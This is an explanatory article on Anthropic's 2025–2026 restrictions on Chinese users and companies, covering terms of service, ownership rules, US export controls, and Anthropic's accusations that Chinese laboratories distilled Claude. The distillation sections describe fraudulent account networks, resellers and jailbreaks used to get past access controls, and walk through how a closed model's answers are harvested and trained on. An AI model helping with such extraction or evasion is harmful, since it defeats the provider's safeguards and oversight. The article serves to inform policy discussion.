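# Anthropic's 2026 crackdown on the use of Claude by Chinese developers and companies

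## What Claude is and why programmers in China wanted it

Claude is a family of AI models sold by Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China, but many programmers there use it, and at the start of July 2026 the company's efforts to stop them became a public dispute. Reddit users had noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, covertly flagged people who seemed to be in China or to have ties to Chinese AI laboratories. Gizmodo's *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* reported that an Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, replied on 30 June that this was an experiment to counter unauthorised resellers and copying of the model, and that the next release should remove it. Two days later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was also tightening its defences against Chinese companies' workarounds, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic targets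 loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026).

In the same week, the US government lifted a June order that had required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July. It also offered to work with the government on voluntary security standards, and with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards.

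### Claude, Claude Code and three ways to pay

Claude takes in text and produces text, including computer code. It runs on servers controlled by Anthropic or a cloud company, and customers never receive a copy. Several Chinese laboratories instead publish "open-weight" models. Anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines. Anthropic can therefore cut off a user, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do once the files are released.

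Claude Code is a program that lets Claude carry out tasks on a programmer's own computer. The user opens the terminal, the window for typed commands, enters "claude" and describes the job in plain English. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, it can write code, edit local files, build apps and do research on the internet, among other things. The program sends the request and the relevant code to Claude, which replies with a next step, such as opening a file or running a test. The program then carries out that step and sends back the result. One job can take dozens of these rounds, which send parts of the user's code to Claude's server.

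Claude Code spread quickly. JetBrains, which sells programming software and has its own coding assistants, surveys professional developers worldwide. According to its *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), the share using Claude Code at work rose from roughly 3% in April–June 2025 to 18% in January 2026, and 91% of users were satisfied. By May–July 2026 the share was about 39%, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). In a January interview with Axios (2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University attributed part of the excitement to steady improvement in the underlying models rather than to any one breakthrough.

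Customers can buy access in three ways, and Anthropic sees a different amount of each.

A subscription costs a flat monthly fee, up to $200 for the plan that heavy users of Claude Code choose, with caps on use.

A customer's own software sends requests to Claude through the API, or application programming interface. Anthropic charges for API use by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Companies that build products on Claude generally need the API.

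The third way is to buy through a cloud provider. Under Anthropic's terms for Google's cloud (2024), the customer paid Google at Anthropic's published rates. Anthropic received usage data, such as volume, but had no access to the customer's prompts or the model's answers. It had to ask Google to cut off a customer.

The gap between flat and metered prices was once much larger. In the summer of 2025 a Beijing programmer, Liu Xiaopai, ran up $50,000 worth of use in a month on a $200 plan, about 250 times what he paid. Liu told Afra Wang, in *Story of A Beijing Vibe Coder*, that Anthropic then tightened its caps three times, and that by the autumn a new subscriber could get at most $6,000 to $7,000 of use a month. That was still about thirty times the fee, which left room for resellers.

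### The regional terms before September 2025

Liu also corrected his interviewer, who had described a recent ban on Chinese users. Claude had never been permitted in China, he said, "not for a single day". The documents support this from at least 1 May 2024, when Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) took effect, allowing use only "in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports". The terms for Google's cloud contained the same sentence. For individual subscribers in Europe, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* limited use to a similar list of countries, and the company reserved the right to reject orders from countries where it did not sell. China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were not on the list, as RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* noted. Anthropic has given only general reasons, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks".

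The regional restriction was a term of a contract. A programmer in Shanghai who opened an account with a foreign telephone number broke an agreement with Anthropic, but the regional clause did not make that a crime. As a supplier, Anthropic could suspend the account, end the agreement or take the customer to arbitration in San Francisco. It could also change the terms on thirty days' notice. A separate clause in the 2024 terms forbade customers to pass the service to people or countries where US export rules or sanctions prohibited it. Anthropic would probably not have needed both that clause and the list of supported countries if the list only restated those rules.

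An export control, by contrast, binds the seller. The June 2026 order applied to Anthropic regardless of what its contracts allowed, and it covered even the company's own foreign employees.

Chinese law was also an obstacle, but a weaker one in practice, and most of the pressure came from Anthropic. Providers of AI services in China must register them and pass a security assessment, and Claude's resellers have done neither. But Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, judged that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to keep developers away from American models.

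Anthropic's older terms restricted customers by location and did not address who owned them, so a Chinese group could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy Claude there. Anthropic acknowledged this loophole in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the post that barred Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate.

### OpenAI's cut-off in 2024

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acted against Chinese users before Anthropic did. It had a similar list of supported countries but for a long time enforced it loosely against developers. In June 2024 it told API customers in China that their traffic came from an unsupported region and that it would start blocking such traffic on 9 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) said OpenAI was enforcing an existing policy, though Bloomberg could not establish what had prompted the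 move. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) named North Korea, Iran and Russia as other unsupported places, and Wency Chen of the South China Morning Post added Hong Kong.

ChatGPT had been unavailable in China almost from the beginning. Brandom (2024) argued in *OpenAI Cuts Its Last and Most Important Link to China* that the API mattered more, because other companies used it to build apps that filled out forms, flagged problems in internal data or automated other work at scale. Two Chinese suppliers, Alibaba and Zhipu, took the opportunity to post notices inviting OpenAI's customers to switch to them.

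In 2024, OpenAI restricted access according to where traffic came from. Its email, quoted by Futu (2024), said that to keep their access, customers had to connect from within a supported country, so a Chinese firm with an office abroad could still use OpenAI's services from there. Anthropic's rule was the same in this respect until September 2025. Anthropic later enforced its rules more strictly than OpenAI did. When Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026, OpenAI had the same regional prohibition but no such check, according to Juro Osawa of The Information (2026). A Beijing founder who lost access to Claude Code that week switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

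### Distillation

Anthropic's stated worries about Chinese access include distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Suppose a laboratory writes 10,000 coding tasks, sends them to a strong model and stores the answers. It then trains its own model on the tasks and answers, adjusting the model's parameters to make each stored answer a more likely output for its task. If this works, the weaker model gets better at new tasks of the same kind, even though nobody at the laboratory wrote a solution or saw the strong model's parameters. Anthropic counts each request and its reply as one exchange, so this example involves 10,000 exchanges.

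Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", though it accuses Chinese laboratories of abusing the technique. AI laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and an outside laboratory may distil a strong model if its owner agrees.

Anthropic objects to distillation without permission. Under its 2024 terms, customers who kept to the agreement owned the answers they received, but they could not use the service to train competing models without Anthropic's express approval. The current *Commercial Terms of Service* keep that restriction and add a ban on reselling. The training restriction is hard to enforce because a request for working code can look the same whether the customer means to use the code or train on it.

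### The Chinese companies

Seven companies recur in what follows. Some built rivals to Claude, some had staff who used it, and several did both.

- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models in its laboratory of that name and sells a coding tool called Qoder.
- **Ant**, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment service Alipay.
- **ByteDance**, the parent company of TikTok, makes its own AI models and Trae, which The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* counts with Qoder among the domestic alternatives to Claude Code.
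- **DeepSeek** is a laboratory in Hangzhou whose V3 and R1 models "reset the whole AI conversation" in 2025, in the words of Fortune (2026).
- **Moonshot**, the start-up behind the Kimi models, has Alibaba among its investors and was worth $10 billion at its January 2026 funding round.
- **MiniMax** is a start-up that released an open model, M2.5, early in 2026, when Fortune (2026) found nearly every major Chinese laboratory updating its models.
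- **Zhipu**, also called Z.ai or Knowledge Atlas, makes the GLM models; its Hong Kong shares had risen more than 800% between their January 2026 debut and mid-June, by the count of Fortune (2026).

### Why programmers preferred Claude Code

Chinese programmers could choose from many domestic AI assistants. The evidence that they wanted Claude anyway comes mostly from interviews. In January 2026 Afra Wang met a few dozen developers working on AI in Hangzhou, Liangzhu and Shanghai and found that none used a Chinese coding tool. They used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor (an American code editor that connects to various models) or Google's Antigravity, and they mentioned Claude more than any other model. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) reproduced remarks in which Wang allowed for "some confirmation bias". WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*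 (2026) reported similar accounts from academics and from engineers at several technology companies.

People said they wanted Claude for its quality. Qian told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and that in coding "you can obviously tell the gap". A gap of that size probably matters more in a tool like Claude Code than in a chatbot, because the model takes many steps by itself and an early mistake spoils the later ones. Liu, for example, would have Claude invent 10,000 names for a new product and check which web addresses were free, then go to bed. The results were ready five or six hours later. He said he didn't mind wasting tokens if it saved him time. Working this way, he ran a dozen or more small products for customers abroad and earned about $1 million a year.

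Rivalry between China and the United States deterred few people from using Claude. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told WIRED that Chinese engineers and policymakers are much less reluctant to use American products than Americans are to use Chinese ones.

The survey evidence is more mixed. JetBrains' *Insights Into China's Developer Landscape*, which reports on the 2025 survey, found that Claude and ChatGPT were far less common in China than elsewhere, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Lingma were widely used. This does not refute the interviews, because the survey was conducted in spring 2025, when hardly anyone anywhere used Claude Code, and respondents had to choose from a fixed list of models. The survey also found that 25% of developers in China used Cursor, compared with 12% worldwide. According to The Information, programmers in China could reach Anthropic's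 models through Cursor until its maker blocked that access, so some of these Cursor users presumably used Claude. JetBrains has published no 2026 figure for Claude Code use in China.

The other number in circulation comes from the research firm IDC, which gave Alibaba's Qoder a market share of 47.6%. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, had not found IDC's method but guessed that it surveyed companies. If so, the figure would reflect the tools that employers had adopted rather than the ones employees used. A widely read post on the Chinese forum Zhihu, which Ding translated, supports that guess. According to the post, big technology firms had long treated Claude Code as something to "secretly use", and their programmers rarely used the in-house tools. The post is one person's account, though Ding thought it drew on inside knowledge of the industry.

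The preference seems to have been strong among people who built AI products or worked at leading technology firms. Nobody has reliably measured how far it extended among the millions of other programmers in China.

In September 2025 Zhipu introduced a coding subscription at 20 to 200 yuan a month (about $3 to $28), which KrASIA put at roughly a tenth of the price of its American counterpart. Resellers offered equally steep discounts on Claude, which took away much of that price advantage. It was less clear how the models compared in quality. In the autumn of 2025 Liu believed that Zhipu's GLM-4.6 already outperformed Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released that spring, and that Chinese coding models had gone from two years behind to six months behind since January. He was still using Claude Code through an account in his British company's name, and when asked whether he would eventually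 give it up, he answered "probably soon".

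## September 2025: the ban on companies majority-owned from China

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies under Chinese control, wherever they operated. Its older terms restricted access by location, which had let Chinese groups buy Claude through subsidiaries in Singapore and other supported countries. The rule was meant to close that loophole.

### What the rule covers

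The rule bars any organisation "whose ownership structures subject them to control from" a place where Anthropic does not offer its products. Anthropic gave the example of an entity more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such places. Because this is only an example, a smaller stake can be enough if it gives control. If a Shanghai company held 40% of a German firm's shares but most of its votes, the German firm would be under control from China.

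The 50% case depends on where the owner is headquartered, not where it is registered. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, are registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou and Shenzhen. The case also counts only companies as owners, so it does not apply if a person in Beijing owns a British company outright, though the broader control test probably does. Liu Xiaopai, the Beijing programmer who kept his Claude account in his British company's name, may have been in this position, although using Claude from Beijing already broke the older terms.

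The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* described the targets as countries that the United States classifies as adversaries, but the rule's wording covers every unsupported region. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* listed Singapore and Taiwan as supported but not mainland China or Hong Kong, so the rule treats a Hong Kong parent company the same as a Shanghai one. Ethiopia was not listed either, so the rule as written would bar an Ethiopian bank's London subsidiary.

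The ban also applied to companies that bought Claude through a cloud provider, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic depended on the cloud providers to enforce the ban on these customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted that Anthropic had not yet explained how it would enforce the policy with cloud resellers.

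### How to count indirect ownership

Suppose a parent company in Hangzhou owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a subsidiary in London. There are two ways to work out whether the parent indirectly owns more than half of the subsidiary.

Multiplying the two 60% stakes gives the parent's economic share, 36%, which is below the threshold. If the subsidiary paid out £100 in dividends and the holding company passed on everything it received, £36 would reach the parent in Hangzhou.

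Checking each link in turn gives the opposite answer. The parent owns a majority of the holding company and can normally choose its directors. The holding company can do the same at the subsidiary, so the parent decides how the London business is run. A third 60% link would reduce the multiplied figure to 21.6%, but the parent would still be in control.

Multiplication can also be the stricter method. Suppose instead that the parent owned 45% of the holding company and 20% of the subsidiary directly, and that the holding company owned the other 80% of the subsidiary. Multiplying gives 36% plus 20%, or 56%, which is over the threshold. Checking each link gives only 20%, because the parent doesn't own a majority of the holding company.

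The ban may also cover firms in which separate Chinese owners together hold a majority. If two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of a firm in Dublin, neither has a majority, but together they hold 60%. Anthropic's wording supports adding the stakes, since it refers to "companies" in the plural and to control from a jurisdiction rather than by a particular shareholder. Its reasoning also supports this, because the Chinese government could pressure both owners. However, two shareholders who never vote together do not control a firm in the ordinary sense.

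Anthropic's September post contained no method for calculating ownership. Its commercial terms as of November 2026 have none either, and they contain no ownership percentage. The terms incorporate a separate Supported Regions Policy, which Anthropic's index of legal documents describes as the countries and regions where it offers access. The help page on where Claude is available lists countries but has no information about owners. The safest assumption for the London subsidiary is probably that Anthropic checks each link in the ownership chain, because its basic test is control and because US government agencies count that way.

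### The US government's 50% rules

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the main American sanctions lists. Under its 50 Percent Rule, sanctions on a person or company extend to any entity in which sanctioned parties together own 50% or more. In OFAC's example, a sanctioned person owns 50% of Entity A, which owns 50% of Entity B. The sanctions cover Entity B, even though the person's indirect stake in it is only 25%.

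The Commerce Department adopted the same standard for export controls on 29 September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Its Entity List names organisations that the department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them with American goods and technology. Previously, these restrictions did not apply to a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed organisation unless Commerce had listed the subsidiary too. The new "Affiliates Rule", published in the Federal Register (2025), extended the restrictions to any foreign entity at least 50% owned by listed parties.

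Commerce also gave an example in which listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of Company C. Their combined stake is exactly 50%, so the restrictions apply to C. Company C owns half of Company D, so they apply to D as well. By the same method, the London subsidiary and the Dublin firm would face restrictions if their Chinese owners were on the Entity List. An equal joint venture between a listed company and an American one would also face them, whereas Anthropic's stated threshold is *more than* 50%.

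The rules differ most in whose subsidiaries they cover. The government rules apply only to affiliates of parties that an agency has named, and Commerce must have "specific and articulable facts" about an organisation before adding it to the Entity List. Anthropic's rule covers the subsidiaries of every company headquartered in China, with no finding against any of them. Commerce also set out a procedure for affiliates to request an exemption, and Anthropic's post contained no equivalent.

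| | Anthropic | Treasury | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners that count | Companies headquartered in any unsupported region | Parties under blocking sanctions | Parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or certain sanctions lists |
| Threshold | More than 50%, or control by other means | 50% or more | 50% or more |
| Separate stakes | No method in the post or commercial terms | Added together | Added together |
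| Chains of companies | No method in the post or commercial terms | Each link checked | Each link checked |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. Commerce suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, as the lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) explained in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. A few days before the suspension was due to end, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the same truce. Anthropic's rule, a private company's policy, stayed in force throughout.

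In November 2026 Commerce adopted another test, closer to Anthropic's. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced AI chips if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The test uses neither a list of named companies nor an ownership percentage. It covers the use of chips but not the sale of access to a model such as Claude.

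### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic's main argument was that companies under the control of a country like China face laws that can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. One objection is that the rule harms firms with no ties to the state. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore, for example, would lose Claude even if nobody had ever suspected it of anything. Anthropic's argument partly answers this objection, because its concern is what a firm could be made to do, and even a firm with a clean record could be forced to cooperate.

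The argument is weaker on what the government would gain. Customers receive Claude's answers, not the model, so a games studio that handed over everything it got from Claude would probably give the government little of strategic value. A company that built a product on Claude for foreign users might hold sensitive data about them, but it would hold the same data if it used another model.

Anthropic could have barred only groups that the US government had already named. But such a list is hard to keep complete, as the Commerce Department has found, because a listed company can set up new subsidiaries and the department has to find and list each one. That is a good reason to extend a ban to the subsidiaries of suspect groups, but it does not justify barring every Chinese-owned company.

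The emphasis on authoritarian government also fits poorly with Anthropic's list of supported countries, which includes Vietnam and Laos, both one-party states, and Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. The post also refers to "adversarial nations", and China's rivalry with the United States seems to explain its treatment better than its form of government does.

A second concern was that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that eventually served Chinese military and intelligence services. Anthropic gave no example in the post. The Decoder underestimated the demand for Claude when it doubted that the ban would have much effect in China for the time being, reasoning that companies there had strong domestic models and would probably continue to rely on them. In 2026 Ant was still giving employees Claude accounts through a network connected to its Singapore entity, according to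 OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. A company that goes to such trouble presumably gets something from Claude that it cannot get from domestic models. This makes the military concern more plausible, though it is not evidence of military use.

Anthropic also said that Chinese companies could use distillation to advance their own models. It offered no evidence at the time and made detailed accusations only in 2026. Its terms already prohibited customers from training competing models on Claude's answers, but the ownership rule also let it refuse likely distillers before they started. The rule does less to stop a laboratory willing to deceive Anthropic, since one that would break the training restriction could also gain access through a reseller or under a false name.

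Anthropic's last reason was that it did not want Chinese companies to use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. Anthropic is one of those companies, so the ban could be seen as protecting its own business. Some evidence suggests otherwise. The company expected to lose sales to American rivals because of the ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called publicly for technological sanctions on China, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted. But concern about China and commercial self-interest are compatible. Alibaba and ByteDance were potential customers that also made competing models, and Anthropic could reasonably have judged that slowing them down was worth more than their fees.

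The practical objection is that Anthropic often cannot tell who owns a customer. Commerce acknowledged the same problem in the Affiliates Rule, citing "opaque ownership structures" and poor ownership data in some countries. It made exporters responsible for determining ownership and liable even for honest mistakes. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot establish how much must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exemption before shipping.

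Anthropic has fewer tools. Its commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. Its identity checks for individual users rely on a personal ID document, which does not show who owns the user's employer. The rule therefore most affects companies that answer questions about their ownership honestly. It can still influence others, since a large group with auditors and foreign investors may not want to break a supplier's terms openly. But the number of companies the rule covers on paper is a poor measure of how many lost access.

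### The cost and the first reaction

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. The figure was published without a time period, so it could refer to existing annual sales or to growth that Anthropic expected to forgo. Anthropic could afford the loss, having announced that same week that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion and had more than 300,000 business customers.

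If the estimate was roughly right, Chinese-controlled companies outside China were already substantial customers or soon would be. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, as saying that the immediate commercial effect might be modest because American AI companies already faced barriers in the Chinese market. He also called the ban the first formal, public one of its kind from a major American AI company.

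Zhipu responded within hours by releasing a toolkit for switching from Claude to its own model, GLM-4.5, according to Tom's Hardware. It promised that customers' existing Claude workflows would continue to work. In principle, this compatibility lets customers redirect their software to Zhipu's servers without rewriting it. Zhipu also offered 20 million free tokens and claimed three times the throughput of Claude's basic tier, at a fraction of the price.

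The offer resembled the notices that Alibaba and Zhipu posted when OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in 2024. This time, the potential customers were often Chinese-owned businesses outside China, which could also switch to OpenAI or Google.

### OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google had adopted a comparable rule by July 2026, ten months after Anthropic's announcement. Both companies confirmed that month that they supplied their models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*. The Pentagon had listed the three parent companies among businesses it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales were still legal, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), because US export controls applied to particular entities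 and places, and Singapore was not restricted.

OpenAI's published rule for its API was still based on location. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) summarises, in Ukrainian, a Financial Times report in which OpenAI said it allowed companies with Chinese owners or managers to use its products in places where it could monitor compliance and detect distillation. OpenAI said a company's origin was not the only factor in its decisions. Google served customers in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbade distillation, and acknowledged that restrictions based on geography alone were easy to get around.

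OpenAI's policy doesn't shut out a games studio that has done nothing wrong, but it relies on OpenAI noticing misuse after a customer has started. In June 2026 OpenAI cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation, and by then they might already have collected many answers. Anthropic's policy is meant to keep such customers out from the start, which requires Anthropic to know who they are. Anthropic admitted in July that its ban was hard to enforce.

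## February to June 2026: accusations that Chinese laboratories copied Claude

When Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, it gave distillation (training a model on another model's answers) as one of its reasons but offered no evidence that anyone was doing it. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of doing so on a larger scale. Between the two accusations, the White House took up the issue and blamed organisations based mainly in China.

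### The February accusations

Anthropic said the three laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them, roughly four-fifths, to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for over 150,000, or about 1%.

Anthropic said MiniMax targeted Claude's abilities in agentic coding, in which a model works on a programming task by itself, and in using and coordinating software tools. It said Moonshot also targeted data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct the reasoning Claude goes through before it answers.

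DeepSeek's requests were fewer but more unusual. In some, it asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. In others, it asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

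Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory "with high confidence". It compared IP addresses, which identify a connection to the internet, and metadata, the information sent with a request besides its text. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

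Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That switch is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary programmers also rush to try new models. The match with the product plans is somewhat harder to explain innocently.

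Since Anthropic would not sell to these laboratories, they got access to Claude through resellers. Anthropic called the resellers' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

This makes the figure of 24,000 accounts hard to interpret. If a laboratory bought access from such a network, many of the accounts attributed to it may also have served other people. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts. If it had 500, each would have averaged about 6,800 exchanges, roughly ten times the average for the three campaigns together. The number of exchanges is therefore a better guide to how much a laboratory took than the number of accounts, provided that Anthropic could separate the laboratories' requests from everyone else's. Anthropic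 published no estimate of its error.

### How a laboratory distils a closed model

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The method works best for someone who controls both models. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the teacher's owner can record these probabilities. If the teacher gives one token 60% and another 30%, the student can learn that both are reasonable. Claude's customers receive only the finished text, so a laboratory that distils Claude has to train the student on that text.

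A laboratory copying Claude begins by choosing prompts in an area where its own model is weak. Anthropic published an approximate example, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with real data and full reasoning. Any customer might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

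The laboratory then stores the replies. A simple question takes one exchange, but an agentic job can take dozens. If a typical job took 30, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to about 430,000 jobs, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could cover nearly 150,000 separate problems. If MiniMax mostly collected long jobs, comparing the raw counts exaggerates the difference between the two.

Worked reasoning is more useful for training than a bare answer. A model that sees only "x = 7" learns little about how to solve the next equation. This is presumably why DeepSeek asked Claude to explain finished answers. The explanation does not have to match how Claude originally reached the answer, as long as it reaches it by sound reasoning.

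The laboratory then filters Claude's replies. It can run the programs Claude wrote and keep the ones that pass their tests, remove near-duplicates, and delete replies in which Claude refuses the task or mentions its own name.

The student then trains on what is left, a step called fine-tuning. For each stored answer, the training software calculates a "loss", which is high when the student finds the answer improbable:

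loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of Claude's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token based on everything before it. A token assigned a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms), while one assigned 50% adds 0.7. The software repeatedly adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss.

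Claude can also act as a grader, so that the student never trains on Claude's text. Suppose the student writes four solutions to a task and Claude scores them 8, 6, 5 and 1 out of ten, for an average of 5. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the software then makes the solutions that scored 8 and 6 more likely in future and the one that scored 1 much less likely, depending on how far each score is from the average. The student can in principle discover solutions that Claude would not have produced. However, grading uses many exchanges. If Claude graded each solution separately, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have covered at most 37,500 tasks with four solutions each. A laboratory can also use Claude only to write the tasks, and generate the solutions and scores by other means.

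None of this reveals Claude's parameters or design. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) made this point in defence of the Chinese laboratories. It argued that a student model cannot learn an efficient architecture from a teacher model's answers, and gave DeepSeek's own attention mechanisms, the parts of a model that relate each token to earlier ones, as examples of Chinese invention. That is correct, but a laboratory can design its own architecture and still train the model partly on another model's answers. The exchange counts do not show how much Chinese models gained from Claude.

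### The security argument and the White House statement

Anthropic presented distillation as a threat to national security as well as a breach of its terms. It argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, so help with bioweapons or cyberattacks could reach foreign governments and, through open-weight releases, anyone. The argument has some merit, because if a laboratory collects only Claude's successful answers, the model it trains on them will not learn Claude's refusals. But the laboratory can train its own safeguards into the model, and none of the requests that Anthropic described concerned weapons. The worry about cyberattacks is more direct, because a model that is good at coding is also likely to be useful for hacking.

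The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, a policy Anthropic supports, and fast progress by Chinese laboratories had seemed to show that the policy was failing. Anthropic replied that this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. It offered no measurement to support "in significant part". The claim about chips is more convincing for reinforcement learning, where the student model must generate huge numbers of trial answers, than for fine-tuning on stored replies, where Claude's servers have already done much of the heavy computation.

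The White House adopted much of this position on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent government departments a memorandum called *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. It described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. According to the text Asia Times quoted, these campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information.

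The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). A day later, however, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Next Web noted that this was three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

Kratsios promised that the government would tell AI companies what it knew about the campaigns and who was behind them, help the companies coordinate, and work with them on best practices for defence. He promised only to "explore a range of measures" for punishment, though the day before a House committee had advanced a bill authorising sanctions.

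OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft. According to Just Security, they shared less than they might have because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to tell each other.

Kratsios also conceded that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the AI industry, and that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The second point makes the accusation more modest than the word "theft" suggests.

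### The June letter about Alibaba

Anthropic next alleged a campaign larger than the earlier three combined. In a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of making more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report on the letter carried by AsiaOne. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that White House officials also received the allegations.

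Anthropic called it the largest known distillation attack against the company. The operators' targets included Claude's agentic reasoning and software engineering skills, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help China sooner match Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic had withheld it from the public. The operators had presumably been using less capable Claude models. The campaign ended four days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so they could not have used it.

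The 28.8 million exchanges came from 25,000 accounts, an average of about 1,150 per account. The campaign lasted 45 days, counting both the first and the last, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. Together the accounts averaged 640,000 a day, or more than seven every second.

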